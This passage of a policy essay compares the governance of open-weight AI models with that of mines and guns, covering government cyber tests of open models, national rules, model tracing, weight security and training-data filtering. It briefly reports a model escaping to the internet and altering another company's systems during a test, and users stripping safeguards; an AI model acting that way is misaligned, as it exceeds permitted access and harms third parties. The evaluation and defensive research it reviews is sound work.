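Other tests give somewhat different results. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another general index in October, above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (53) and below only Opus 5.5 (58). In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. So the best open-weight models seem to be two to four months behind in general ability.

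### What the cyber tests found

General scores are a poor guide to any particular dangerous skill, such as hacking. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking skills of two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models.

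AISI first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. The easiest 18 suited a technical person with no security training, and the hardest eight suited a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

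AISI then had the models attack simulated company networks, which requires a model to plan and carry out a long series of steps by itself. One of these networks, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

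AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones suggests a longer delay, so the four-to-seven-month range describes GLM-5.2 better than open-weight models in general.

The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved. A criminal with thousands of possible targets might prefer a cheap model that often fails to an expensive one that usually succeeds.

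AISI trusts its results from the short tasks more than those from the simulated networks, because it had only a few networks. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a real attack would be harder. But AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them. The study also could not show whether open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

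Kimi K3 gave an early indication. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), just before Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The results are in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
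| Score for exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The score of 76 per cent comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a news report on the test.

K3 had clearly not caught up with April's advance, but it completed the whole attack on The Last Ones in one of ten runs. The two institutes concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself if somebody gave it initial access and told it to. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

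For an ordinary attacker, the gap is smaller than it appears in the table. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to see what the models could do at their best, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on.

Newer results give no sign that the gap is still narrowing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model for hacking, was six to seven months behind. Barry and AISI used different methods, so their results can't show that the gap has widened either.

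A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. Also in October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

The Decoder suggests a reason the gap is wider in hacking than in general ability. An American official has accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the answers of a better one, made by Anthropic. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company copying its models would get few answers about advanced hacking to train on. If this is right, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to open-weight ones. But Epoch AI also found a gap of about seven months in reasoning about assembling IKEA furniture, a topic nobody blocks, so open-weight models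 may be weaker at anything the usual tests don't cover.

### What the United States, China and the European Union allow

The large powers that rejected the mine ban made mines themselves, but the ban still took away many of their customers. Open-weight models are free to download, so other countries cannot put the same pressure on developers by refusing to buy. The United States and China are home to nearly all the leading developers, and neither has strict rules on publishing weights.

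The US government started a voluntary review of the most capable models in 2026, but little is known about it, and it apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy attributes the omission partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a group of small technology companies, who were worried about possible restrictions on Chinese models, which many American start-ups use. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that the government was almost certain to put some Chinese companies on a trade blacklist.

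MacCarthy thinks the exemption makes no sense. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's systems. Under the exemption, Muse Spark 1.2 could avoid the review because Meta plans to publish its weights. Opponents reply that reviewing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless, since users can remove them within minutes. This is a good reason not to rely on the safeguards, but a review could measure what the model can do without them, as AISI and CAISI did with the American models.

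In July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some commentators took this as a promise that Chinese companies would keep publishing weights. Webster points out that Xi also asked for security and control in the same speech, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance these with openness. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see a tiered system emerging. Under this system, companies could release basic models freely but would need a security review for the most advanced ones, and the most sensitive would stay in China.

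New draft export controls that China published on 16 October, covering 23 AI technologies, go some way in this direction. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that they would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. Open-source exports would need only a simplified licence, and anything already public would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

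Companies already have to register certain transfers while they wait for the final rules. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites an account linked to state media as saying that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly abroad. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro while the government was still collecting comments on the draft, so the proposal has not stopped leading companies from publishing weights. Webster believes the government could stop them at any time, which would mean it has tolerated every major Chinese release so far.

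The European Union's AI Act also applies to open-weight models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. A voluntary code recommends the same basic safety measures before release for open and closed models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that, for open-weight models, the code places less emphasis on monitoring after release and more on precautions beforehand and clear warnings to users.

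Under EU guidelines, people who alter a model take on its developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, objects that removing a model's safeguards takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous changes escape the rule. The EU also has few leading developers of its own, of which the French company Mistral is the best known. EU rules therefore affect the strongest open-weight models mainly when American and Chinese companies want to do business in Europe.

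### Property by property

| | Anti-personnel mines | Rifles | Gun files | Open model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Low | Moderate | Almost nothing, but somebody must print each gun | Almost nothing |
| Recall | Slow and dangerous, but possible | Possible for guns that police or armies can find | Impossible | Impossible |
| Visibility | Hidden until somebody finds it or steps on it | Often visible, usually with a serial number | The file is hidden but the gun is not | The file is hidden, and often its use is too |
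| Lawful use | Military only, outside the ban | Hunting, sport, police, armies | Disputed | Very many uses |
| Who can make the original | Many countries and armed groups | Factories in many countries | Individual designers | A few companies |
| Equipment needed | None | Cartridges | A printer and usually factory-made cartridges | A home computer for small models, costly servers for the largest |
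| Useful life | Decades | Decades | No clear limit | No clear limit, but better models appear within months |
| Harm from one use | Usually one or a few people | Usually one or a few people | The same as other guns | Usually none, but possibly very great |

Because model weights are easy to copy, a single breach matters far more than it does with rifles. If nine companies withhold their weights and a tenth publishes those of an equally good model, anyone can still get a model of that quality.

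Partial restraint can still give defenders more time, and Raschka's figures give a rough idea of how much. If Chinese companies had published nothing, the best open-weight model in early December would have been Amazon's Ergo, and the gap between open and closed models would have been about six months instead of three. Three months is a short delay, but it would double the time defenders have to prepare.

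Another major difference is that open-weight models have more lawful uses. Most armies could manage without mines, which made a ban possible. Open-weight models have many more supporters because people use them for ordinary work, and even for security. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Poorer countries have a particular interest in these models. Gomes cites a finding that only 30 countries have public cloud centres with the specialised chips that AI needs, so most others cannot train a large model but can adapt a published one. African and Latin American governments, whose votes helped keep the mine ban strict, might therefore oppose a ban on open weights.

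Harm from open weights is also harder to count than harm from mines. Most uses of a model harm nobody, but one successful attack on a widely used program could affect millions of people. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against taking this as evidence of safety. The tests of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 show what such models can do, not how often criminals use them.

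Old models remain usable, but some of their danger fades. A rifle from the 1970s is as deadly as ever, whereas developers have since fixed software flaws covered in a 2024 model's training data, and defenders now have better models. These changes help less with dangers that no software update can remove. MacCarthy recounts that a researcher asked an altered Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus, and it produced an answer. Such an answer may be wrong or useless, but accurate instructions for making a virus would not go out of date within a few years.

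MacCarthy also compares a ban on dangerous open-weight models with a ban on guns, and argues that many countries have banned guns and become safer, in reply to gun owners who say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. Most people would get a banned model from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on a large company's servers, and both are subject to American law. The history of gun files suggests that taking a file down does little to stop a determined person. But MacCarthy's argument is stronger for the largest models than for gun files, because a copy is of little use without the servers to run it.

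### Are weights like encryption or like centrifuges?

Opponents of controls sometimes compare model weights to encryption software. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the programs spread abroad anyway. These opponents argue that controls on weights will fail in the same way, whereas controls on the centrifuges that enrich uranium can work because centrifuges are scarce and hard to build. A commentary in Just Security argues that export controls may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people all over the world are adapting published models. Gomes adds that a ban could push users towards foreign providers and informal channels that nobody supervises.

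The comparison with encryption works well once a company has published the weights, because no government can then collect all the copies. But it works badly for training. A professor could write an encryption program alone, but the chips needed to train a leading model are concentrated in a few countries, which makes training more like enriching uranium. According to figures Gomes cites, the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15 per cent.

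Encryption also mainly protects the people who use it. When the export controls failed, police and spies found some messages harder to read, but nobody gained a tool for breaking into other people's computers. The spread of a model that can attack company networks would do more damage. So governments have more reason to try to contain weights, even if doing so is as hard as containing encryption.

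### The largest difference in each direction

Open weights are harder to govern than mines or rifles mainly because nobody can recall them. The Mine Ban Treaty came decades too late to stop armies from building huge stockpiles, but its members could still destroy theirs. A late rule on open weights would do almost nothing about models already published. So any decision about a dangerous model has to come before its release, when the developer may not yet know everything the model can do.

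The main advantage in governing open-weight models is that few organisations can train a leading one. The mine ban needed well over a hundred governments to give up the weapon, whereas rules in the United States and China could cover nearly all developers of the most capable open-weight models. But either country could undo the other's restraint. If an American company withholds a model it considers too dangerous to publish, a Chinese developer may release an equivalent a few months later.

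This advantage probably applies only to the newest abilities. Distillation and cheaper computing make it easier to match an existing model, so the number of companies able to reach any given level keeps growing. But today's gap is only a few months because a handful of companies that can train excellent models choose to give them away, so it does not show how quickly that number grows. If those companies kept their best weights private, the gap would last until someone else trained and published a comparable model, which could take much longer.

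## Marking and tracing open AI models

Police trace a rifle by reading its serial number and asking the manufacturer, then each later owner, to check their records. An open-weight model could have a rough equivalent of each part of this system. The serial number could be a code calculated from the model's file or a pattern hidden in its weights. A public list of released models and the models they were built from could serve as the records. Trace requests would go to the developer or the website that hosts the model.

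A serial number identifies a single rifle, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets an identical file, so a mark in that file identifies the model but not the individual copy.

Investigators might still use such marks to confirm that a file is an exact copy of a known model, to recognise a derived model, or to link a text or cyberattack to the model behind it and the person who ran that model. Exact copies are easy to identify and derived models are often recognisable, but investigators usually cannot link an output to a person.

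Developers have shown little public interest in marking or tracing their models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025. None of the reports mentioned a method for tracing a model's origin, though some developers may use one without saying so.

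### Exact copies

A file hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Identical files always have the same hash, and with a modern hash function, the chance that two different files share a hash is negligible, even if they differ by a single number. If a developer publishes a model's hash, anyone can check whether another file is an exact copy. But fine-tuning the model, or even compressing it to save memory, changes the hash, so the modified copy no longer matches.

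A signed release record adds the developer's name. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. This protects people from downloading a doctored file passed off as the original. It does little against a person who alters a model and publishes it unsigned, because most models are unsigned and a missing signature doesn't stand out.

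A more ambitious record would prove how the developer trained the model, for example by showing that the training data excluded certain dangerous material. According to Casper and colleagues, producing such a proof for a large model currently takes far too much computing power.

### Marks hidden in the weights

A developer can also train a model to give an odd, prearranged answer to a secret prompt. If a suspect model gives the same answer, it probably comes from the marked one, since an unrelated model should rarely give that answer by chance.

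*Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) tested whether such marks survive ordinary fine-tuning. For each of several models, the researchers took ten versions with working marks, so detection started at 100 per cent, and fine-tuned them on general instructions or medical conversations. Nearly all the versions with three or seven billion parameters kept their marks, while a few versions of the smallest models lost theirs. Ten versions per model is a small sample, and nobody was trying to remove the marks.

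Hidden marks work most like serial numbers when a developer shares a model privately, because each partner could receive a copy with a different mark and the developer could trace a leaked copy to the partner who received it. Doing the same for a public release would require a differently marked copy for every person who downloads the model, and a record of who each person was. That would defeat much of the purpose of an open release, and people could still pass their copies on.

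The developer also has to add the mark before publishing the weights. Unmarked models that are already public pose the same problem as unmarked rifles in government armouries, except that no government can recall the models to mark them.

### Recognising a model by its answers

An investigator can take a behavioural fingerprint without a planted mark by sending many prompts to a suspect model and comparing its answers with those of a known one. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so the method in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) also measures how often unrelated control models agree with the suspect. Only agreement well above that level counts as evidence.

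Tests of whether one model was derived from another need good controls, because models trained on similar data often behave alike. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of Meta's Llama 2 with those of several other models. Two independently trained models were closer to Llama 2 than CodeLlama was, even though Meta made CodeLlama from Llama 2. A simple comparison of behaviour would therefore have misidentified which models were related.

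The order of a model's training data is a better clue. A model predicts examples from late in its training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the examples at random, so an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, by measuring how well each predicted thousands of passages from the original training data and checking whether it predicted the later passages better.

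In all but six cases, the p-value was at most about one in 100 million, which is the chance that an unrelated model would show a pattern at least that strong. In three of the models that were hardest to trace, obscuring the origin had also made the model much worse at predicting text. The test also suggested that one Pythia model that researchers often use was trained on a different version of the data from the one named in its documentation.

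The main drawback is that the tester must know the order of the training data, which most developers keep secret. Developers can run the test themselves, but outsiders would then have to trust the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

### Comparing the weights of two models

When both models are open, an investigator can compare the weights directly. Training starts from random numbers, so two models that start separately have their internal units in unrelated orders, even if they learn from the same data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but mostly leaves them in place. Zhu and colleagues matched each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checked whether the matched units were in the same positions.

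In a trial on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2's seven-billion-parameter version, the test identified all 69 related pairs out of 210 and separated them clearly from the 141 unrelated ones. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, came from Llama 2.

Simpler comparisons work well until somebody retrains a model very heavily. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives the following scores for an older measure of how similar the weights of two models are, with 1 as the maximum. All six models come from Llama 2:

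| Derived model | Further training, in tokens | Similarity to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance | 5 million | 1.00 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 370 million | 1.00 |
| WizardMath | 1.8 billion | 1.00 |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 0.94 |
| CodeLlama | 500 billion | 0.53 |
| Llemma | 700 billion | 0.51 |

The score falls sharply only after training on hundreds of billions of tokens, which few people can afford. Newer methods also do better on such models. The method in *SELF* (2025) identified all six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 in its test, including some that the older measure missed.

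Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned several of these comparisons into a free tool. It samples a model's weights over the internet, so checking a typical seven-billion-parameter model takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of data instead of a 15-gigabyte download. In tests on 13 derived models whose developers had documented the parent, the tool picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time. It also produced no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. It mistook one lightly fine-tuned model for a compressed copy, although it still named the right parent.

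The tool can also estimate how much each parent model contributed to a merged model, which combines the weights of several others. In one case, each estimate was within about one percentage point of the published figure.

All these comparisons have limits. Someone who disguises a model's weights can defeat the exact test by Zhu and colleagues. Their second test withstood the changes they tried, but it has no mathematical guarantee. Distillation is a more basic problem because a model that learns from another model's answers shares none of its weights, so comparing weights cannot detect the copying. The American accusation that Moonshot copied from Anthropic concerns distillation, so none of these tools could settle it.

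### From a text back to a model

A text watermark is a slight bias toward certain words that readers won't notice but a detector can find in a long passage. A company that runs a closed model can add the watermark as the model generates text. Users of an open-weight model run the software themselves and can turn the watermark off, so researchers have tried to build the bias into the weights.

Early results were poor. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that these watermarks survived compression but that fine-tuning removed them. *OpenStamp* (2026) tested a newer watermark more rigorously. It set the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text, then measured how much marked text the detector caught as the model was trained further, on up to about 60 million tokens. It also fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, and notes that a watermark can then stay strong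 in general text but weaken in answers to instructions, which are what most people use a chatbot for. The design in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) holds up better than an earlier one when the marked model is merged with another.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tried to link text to a model without any watermark, again using the order of the training data. Their more sensitive method compares the model with copies retrained on the last part of its data in a different order. With 640 tokens of text from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, the typical p-value was about one in 700. In experiments with much smaller models, the method lost its power after the model was fine-tuned on as little as 1 per cent of the original amount of data. Another method, which requires no retraining, needed several hundred thousand tokens.

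These methods could help estimate how much of the text on a social media site comes from a particular model, but they cannot reliably attribute a single post. A cyberattack may be even harder to attribute, because the attacker may leave only a few commands and a short program.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Such a label can show that a machine produced the text, but the Act does not require it to identify the user.

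### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosted 2.9 million models in July 2026, is the nearest thing to a register of open-weight models. Uploaders can name the model theirs was derived from, but they do not have to, and nobody checks whether they name the right one.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these declarations to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. They found 191,072 declared fine-tuning links, and some families spanned almost 40 generations. About two-thirds of all models had a model card, a page that describes the model. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30 per cent of derived models had cards with a phrase suggesting that software had written them.

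*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 1.5 million models and found that fewer than 30 per cent had a parent model listed. The rest include original models, which have no parent, so a missing entry does not always mean the record is incomplete.

Even when a model's parent is known, the record often leaves out how it was modified. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half the entries for licence and type of change were empty. They trained software to fill the gaps from each model's settings file and tags, which raised the number of chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. The added links include the software's guesses, so they are useful leads but weak evidence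 in a dispute.

Honest documentation would solve much of the tracing problem with less effort. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tested a program that ranks the possible parents of a derived model, on a scale where 1 means it always puts the true parent first. The program scored about 0.55 using only the known links between models, and 0.83 when it could also use parents named in the model cards.

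Reconstructing a whole family tree from the models themselves is harder than testing whether two models are related. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared 18 image generators whose relationships were already known. Closely related models tended to have similar fingerprints, but the correlation was only 0.46. However, long chains of derived models may not matter much in practice, because only 7 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face go to models two or more steps from the original, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

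Hugging Face could make the parent field compulsory and check the answers with a tool like the one by Bin Adil and Aamir. At two minutes each, checking 2.9 million models would take about 4,000 days of computer time, which a company could spread over many machines. These checks would be much easier than comparing every model with every other, but they would find only parents on a list of known originals and would miss every model that people keep on their own computers.

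### Two hundred false matches

A test that is accurate for one pair of models can produce mostly false matches when run on a whole website. Suppose a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in 10,000. An investigator who searches 2 million models for descendants of one model will get about 200 false matches. If the site has only 50 real descendants and the test finds them all, four out of five matches will be wrong. The investigator then needs other evidence, such as upload dates, model cards or the other models from the same account. The investigator can probably rule out any model uploaded before its supposed parent existed.

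Small experiments cannot show that a test is even this accurate. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons, but a test with a true error rate of almost 3 per cent could also make none by luck. At that rate, a search of 2 million models would produce more than 50,000 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that their result means only "no errors at this scale". They regard a false accusation as worse than a missed match, so their tool gives no firm verdict when the evidence is weak.

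Their caution comes partly from a dispute in July 2025. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of a model from the Chinese company Huawei and one from Alibaba. Huawei denied copying the model. The number was hard to interpret until people could compare it with the scores of unrelated models, which usually fall between 0.3 and 0.7. No neutral party was able to repeat the analysis.

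Stricter tests largely prevent chance matches. With a threshold of one in 100 million, a search of 2 million models should produce no false matches if the test's assumptions hold. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, which gives investigators a small set of possible ancestors that includes all the true ones with a chosen level of confidence. Watermark detectors need more improvement, because a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of texts would flag 10,000 of every million unwatermarked posts.

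### How well firearms tracing fits

Marks and origin tests are most useful against honest or careless copying. In 2024, for example, outsiders showed that Llama3-V had copied much of its model from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Family trees could also help with safety. If researchers discover a hidden flaw in a popular model, a good tree would show which derived models may have inherited it, so that Hugging Face could remove those models or warn their users.

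Tracing does much less to catch somebody who misuses a model. The developer of an open-weight model is usually known already but, unlike a gun factory, has no list of customers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. Even a complete log of those downloads would list millions of people, most of them innocent, and would leave out anyone who got the file from a friend.

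Investigators learned a good deal from matching marks on weapons from Libya because only a few depots had held those weapons. A match with a model that anyone can download hardly narrows the list of suspects, but it could still help governments, much as tracing many crime guns to one shop helps the police. If investigators repeatedly found that the same model had been used in serious attacks, governments would have evidence about which releases had done harm and could use it when deciding how to treat the next one.

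Users of the largest models are the easiest to trace, because few people can run these models at home. Anyone who rents servers to run one leaves payment and account records with the cloud company, and checking customers' identities would probably reveal more about the user than any mark in the weights.

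## Guarding model weights and limiting non-state access

Armies lose rifles through theft, capture and corruption, whereas developers of open-weight models give the weights away on purpose. Before release, a developer can treat a model much as a careful army treats its stockpile, by locking it up, inspecting it and removing anything too dangerous to keep. After release, nobody can recall the files, and governments can control only what people need to run them.

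### Locking up the weights

Theft matters most for closed models, because a thief who published the weights would immediately turn a closed model into an open-weight one. The theft would also be harder to notice than the theft of a rifle, because copying a file leaves the original in place. An inventory check would not reveal it, so a company has to log who opens the file and monitor how much data leaves its network.

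In January 2025 the US government put export controls on the weights of advanced closed models and set security standards for approved data centres, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025 a new administration said it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026, including the export category for weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. The leading companies still have a strong commercial interest in guarding their best models. But that interest gives them more reason to prevent lost sales than harm to strangers, just as governments have more reason to prevent explosions in their arms depots than thefts that arm a neighbour's rebels.

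Guarding a model's weights also does not prevent distillation, since a rival needs only the model's answers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) gives this as one reason the leading American labs keep even their older models closed.

### Testing and staged release

Casper and colleagues want testers to alter an open-weight model before its release and measure what it can then do, because some users will alter it too. They also recommend staged release, in which the developer first gives people limited access, watches how they use the model, and can change its plans before publishing the weights. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people can keep running the weights they have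 downloaded.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in roughly this order, with about a month between steps. A delay helps only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release. The government testers who examined Kimi K3 before its release had no power to stop that release.

MacCarthy therefore argues that a compulsory review would need to come with a ban on models that fail it. The dri.es blog post *Responsibility follows control* sets a higher bar for blocking a release. It calls for extraordinary evidence, and only supports a block where safeguards in products and rules on their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. That is sensible for most models. But the most convincing evidence, a serious attack carried out with the model, can come only after the release, so a regulator would have to accept strong test results as enough.

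In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the US government had not published the framework for its own review, so outsiders cannot judge how it would handle such a case.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and users of an open-weight model can undo the training. Filtering that knowledge out of the training data is closer to destroying a weapons stockpile than to locking it up, because the model never learns the material.

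In the main experiment, which dates from 2025, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in what the researchers had removed from the training data. The team used related biology that is fairly harmless in itself as a stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons.

The researchers' software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and more than 90 per cent passed without further review. A small language model could then classify the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second step and removed every flagged document, 8 or 9 per cent of the total. The two-step process used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

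The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the removed biology when they had to answer without a list of options. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing biology, as an attacker might, for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens of text. The filtered models improved but stayed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

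O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get, since the dataset they used and its tests cost its makers over $200,000. Nobody knows how much a genuinely dangerous dataset would cost or how well it would work.

A more basic weakness of filtering is that it doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When the researchers included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage. The tests also used multiple-choice questions and small models; Kimi K3.1 Pro has more than 400 times as many parameters.

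### What has followed

In the University of Oxford's announcement, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That was too strong, because the models did learn something from the extra training. Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since become much more doubtful. In a 2026 post, O'Brien worries that the paper gave "a too rosy picture" and that companies are treating filtering as a complete solution. In 2025, O'Brien thought an attacker with the right documents would gain little from a chatbot. By late 2026, teams of AI agents were greatly helping even O'Brien, an experienced programmer.

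Later experiments have made filtering harder to undo. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on filtered data while repeatedly adjusting it to make it worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as with filtering alone. The trade-off with the model's other abilities also improved as models grew. The largest models may not follow this pattern, and a model trained this way could still read dangerous information in a document that somebody gave it.

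*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. Its results suggest that a developer could restore the removed material fairly efficiently, but that this would still be expensive for an attacker. Such filtering would stop amateurs and poorly funded groups more reliably than well-funded ones.

Companies have had mixed results from filtering training data. Casper and colleagues cite a finding by Wallace and others that one filtering method did not work for gpt-oss. Results are hard to compare because companies rarely publish how much data they removed. Moonshot said it had filtered the training data of K3.1 Pro to limit its hacking ability, but according to the discussion under O'Brien's post, the results on the company's own tests were weak. Filtering may be especially unsuitable for hacking because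 defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

Data filtering may be better suited to biology. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the open version of the protein model ESM3 was trained without data on a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), developers of such models adopted filtering before anyone had properly tested how well its effects survive later training.

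Filtering material on biological weapons out of training data looks worthwhile despite its limits, because the material is a small part of what a general model learns and few lawful users would miss it. There is much less evidence that filtering is worthwhile for hacking.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

Once the weights are public, access is easiest to limit through the websites that host them. Casper and colleagues think withdrawing a model from service can make it much less accessible, though existing copies keep circulating. Sites could start by removing models that people have modified to do harm. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, and removing the ones made for this purpose would take nothing away from lawful users.

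Banning a whole website achieves less. China blocks Hugging Face, yet 41 per cent of the models downloaded from it come from Chinese companies, as Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China (2026).

Cloud companies matter because the largest models need their servers, much as most home-made guns need factory cartridges. A company that runs a model for its customers can see their requests, so it could ask for proof of identity only when somebody wants help with tasks such as breaking into a network. A company that only rents out servers usually cannot see how customers use them, so it would have to check identities at the start. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, favours placing duties on the firms that provide access because they are often in the best position to act.

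But any company with enough servers can offer a published model. The Manhattan Institute lists hosts ranging from Amazon and Microsoft to specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. If one host rejects a customer, the customer can try another, so voluntary checks would mostly move suspicious customers to the least careful company. An earlier American plan to make cloud companies report on foreign customers never took effect.

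### The rule on remote access to chips

For years Chinese companies could use advanced American chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to prevent companies from getting around existing limits through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 750 Nvidia H200 chips by Nvidia's published specifications. Linked data centres count together. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on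 such customers after buying the chips.

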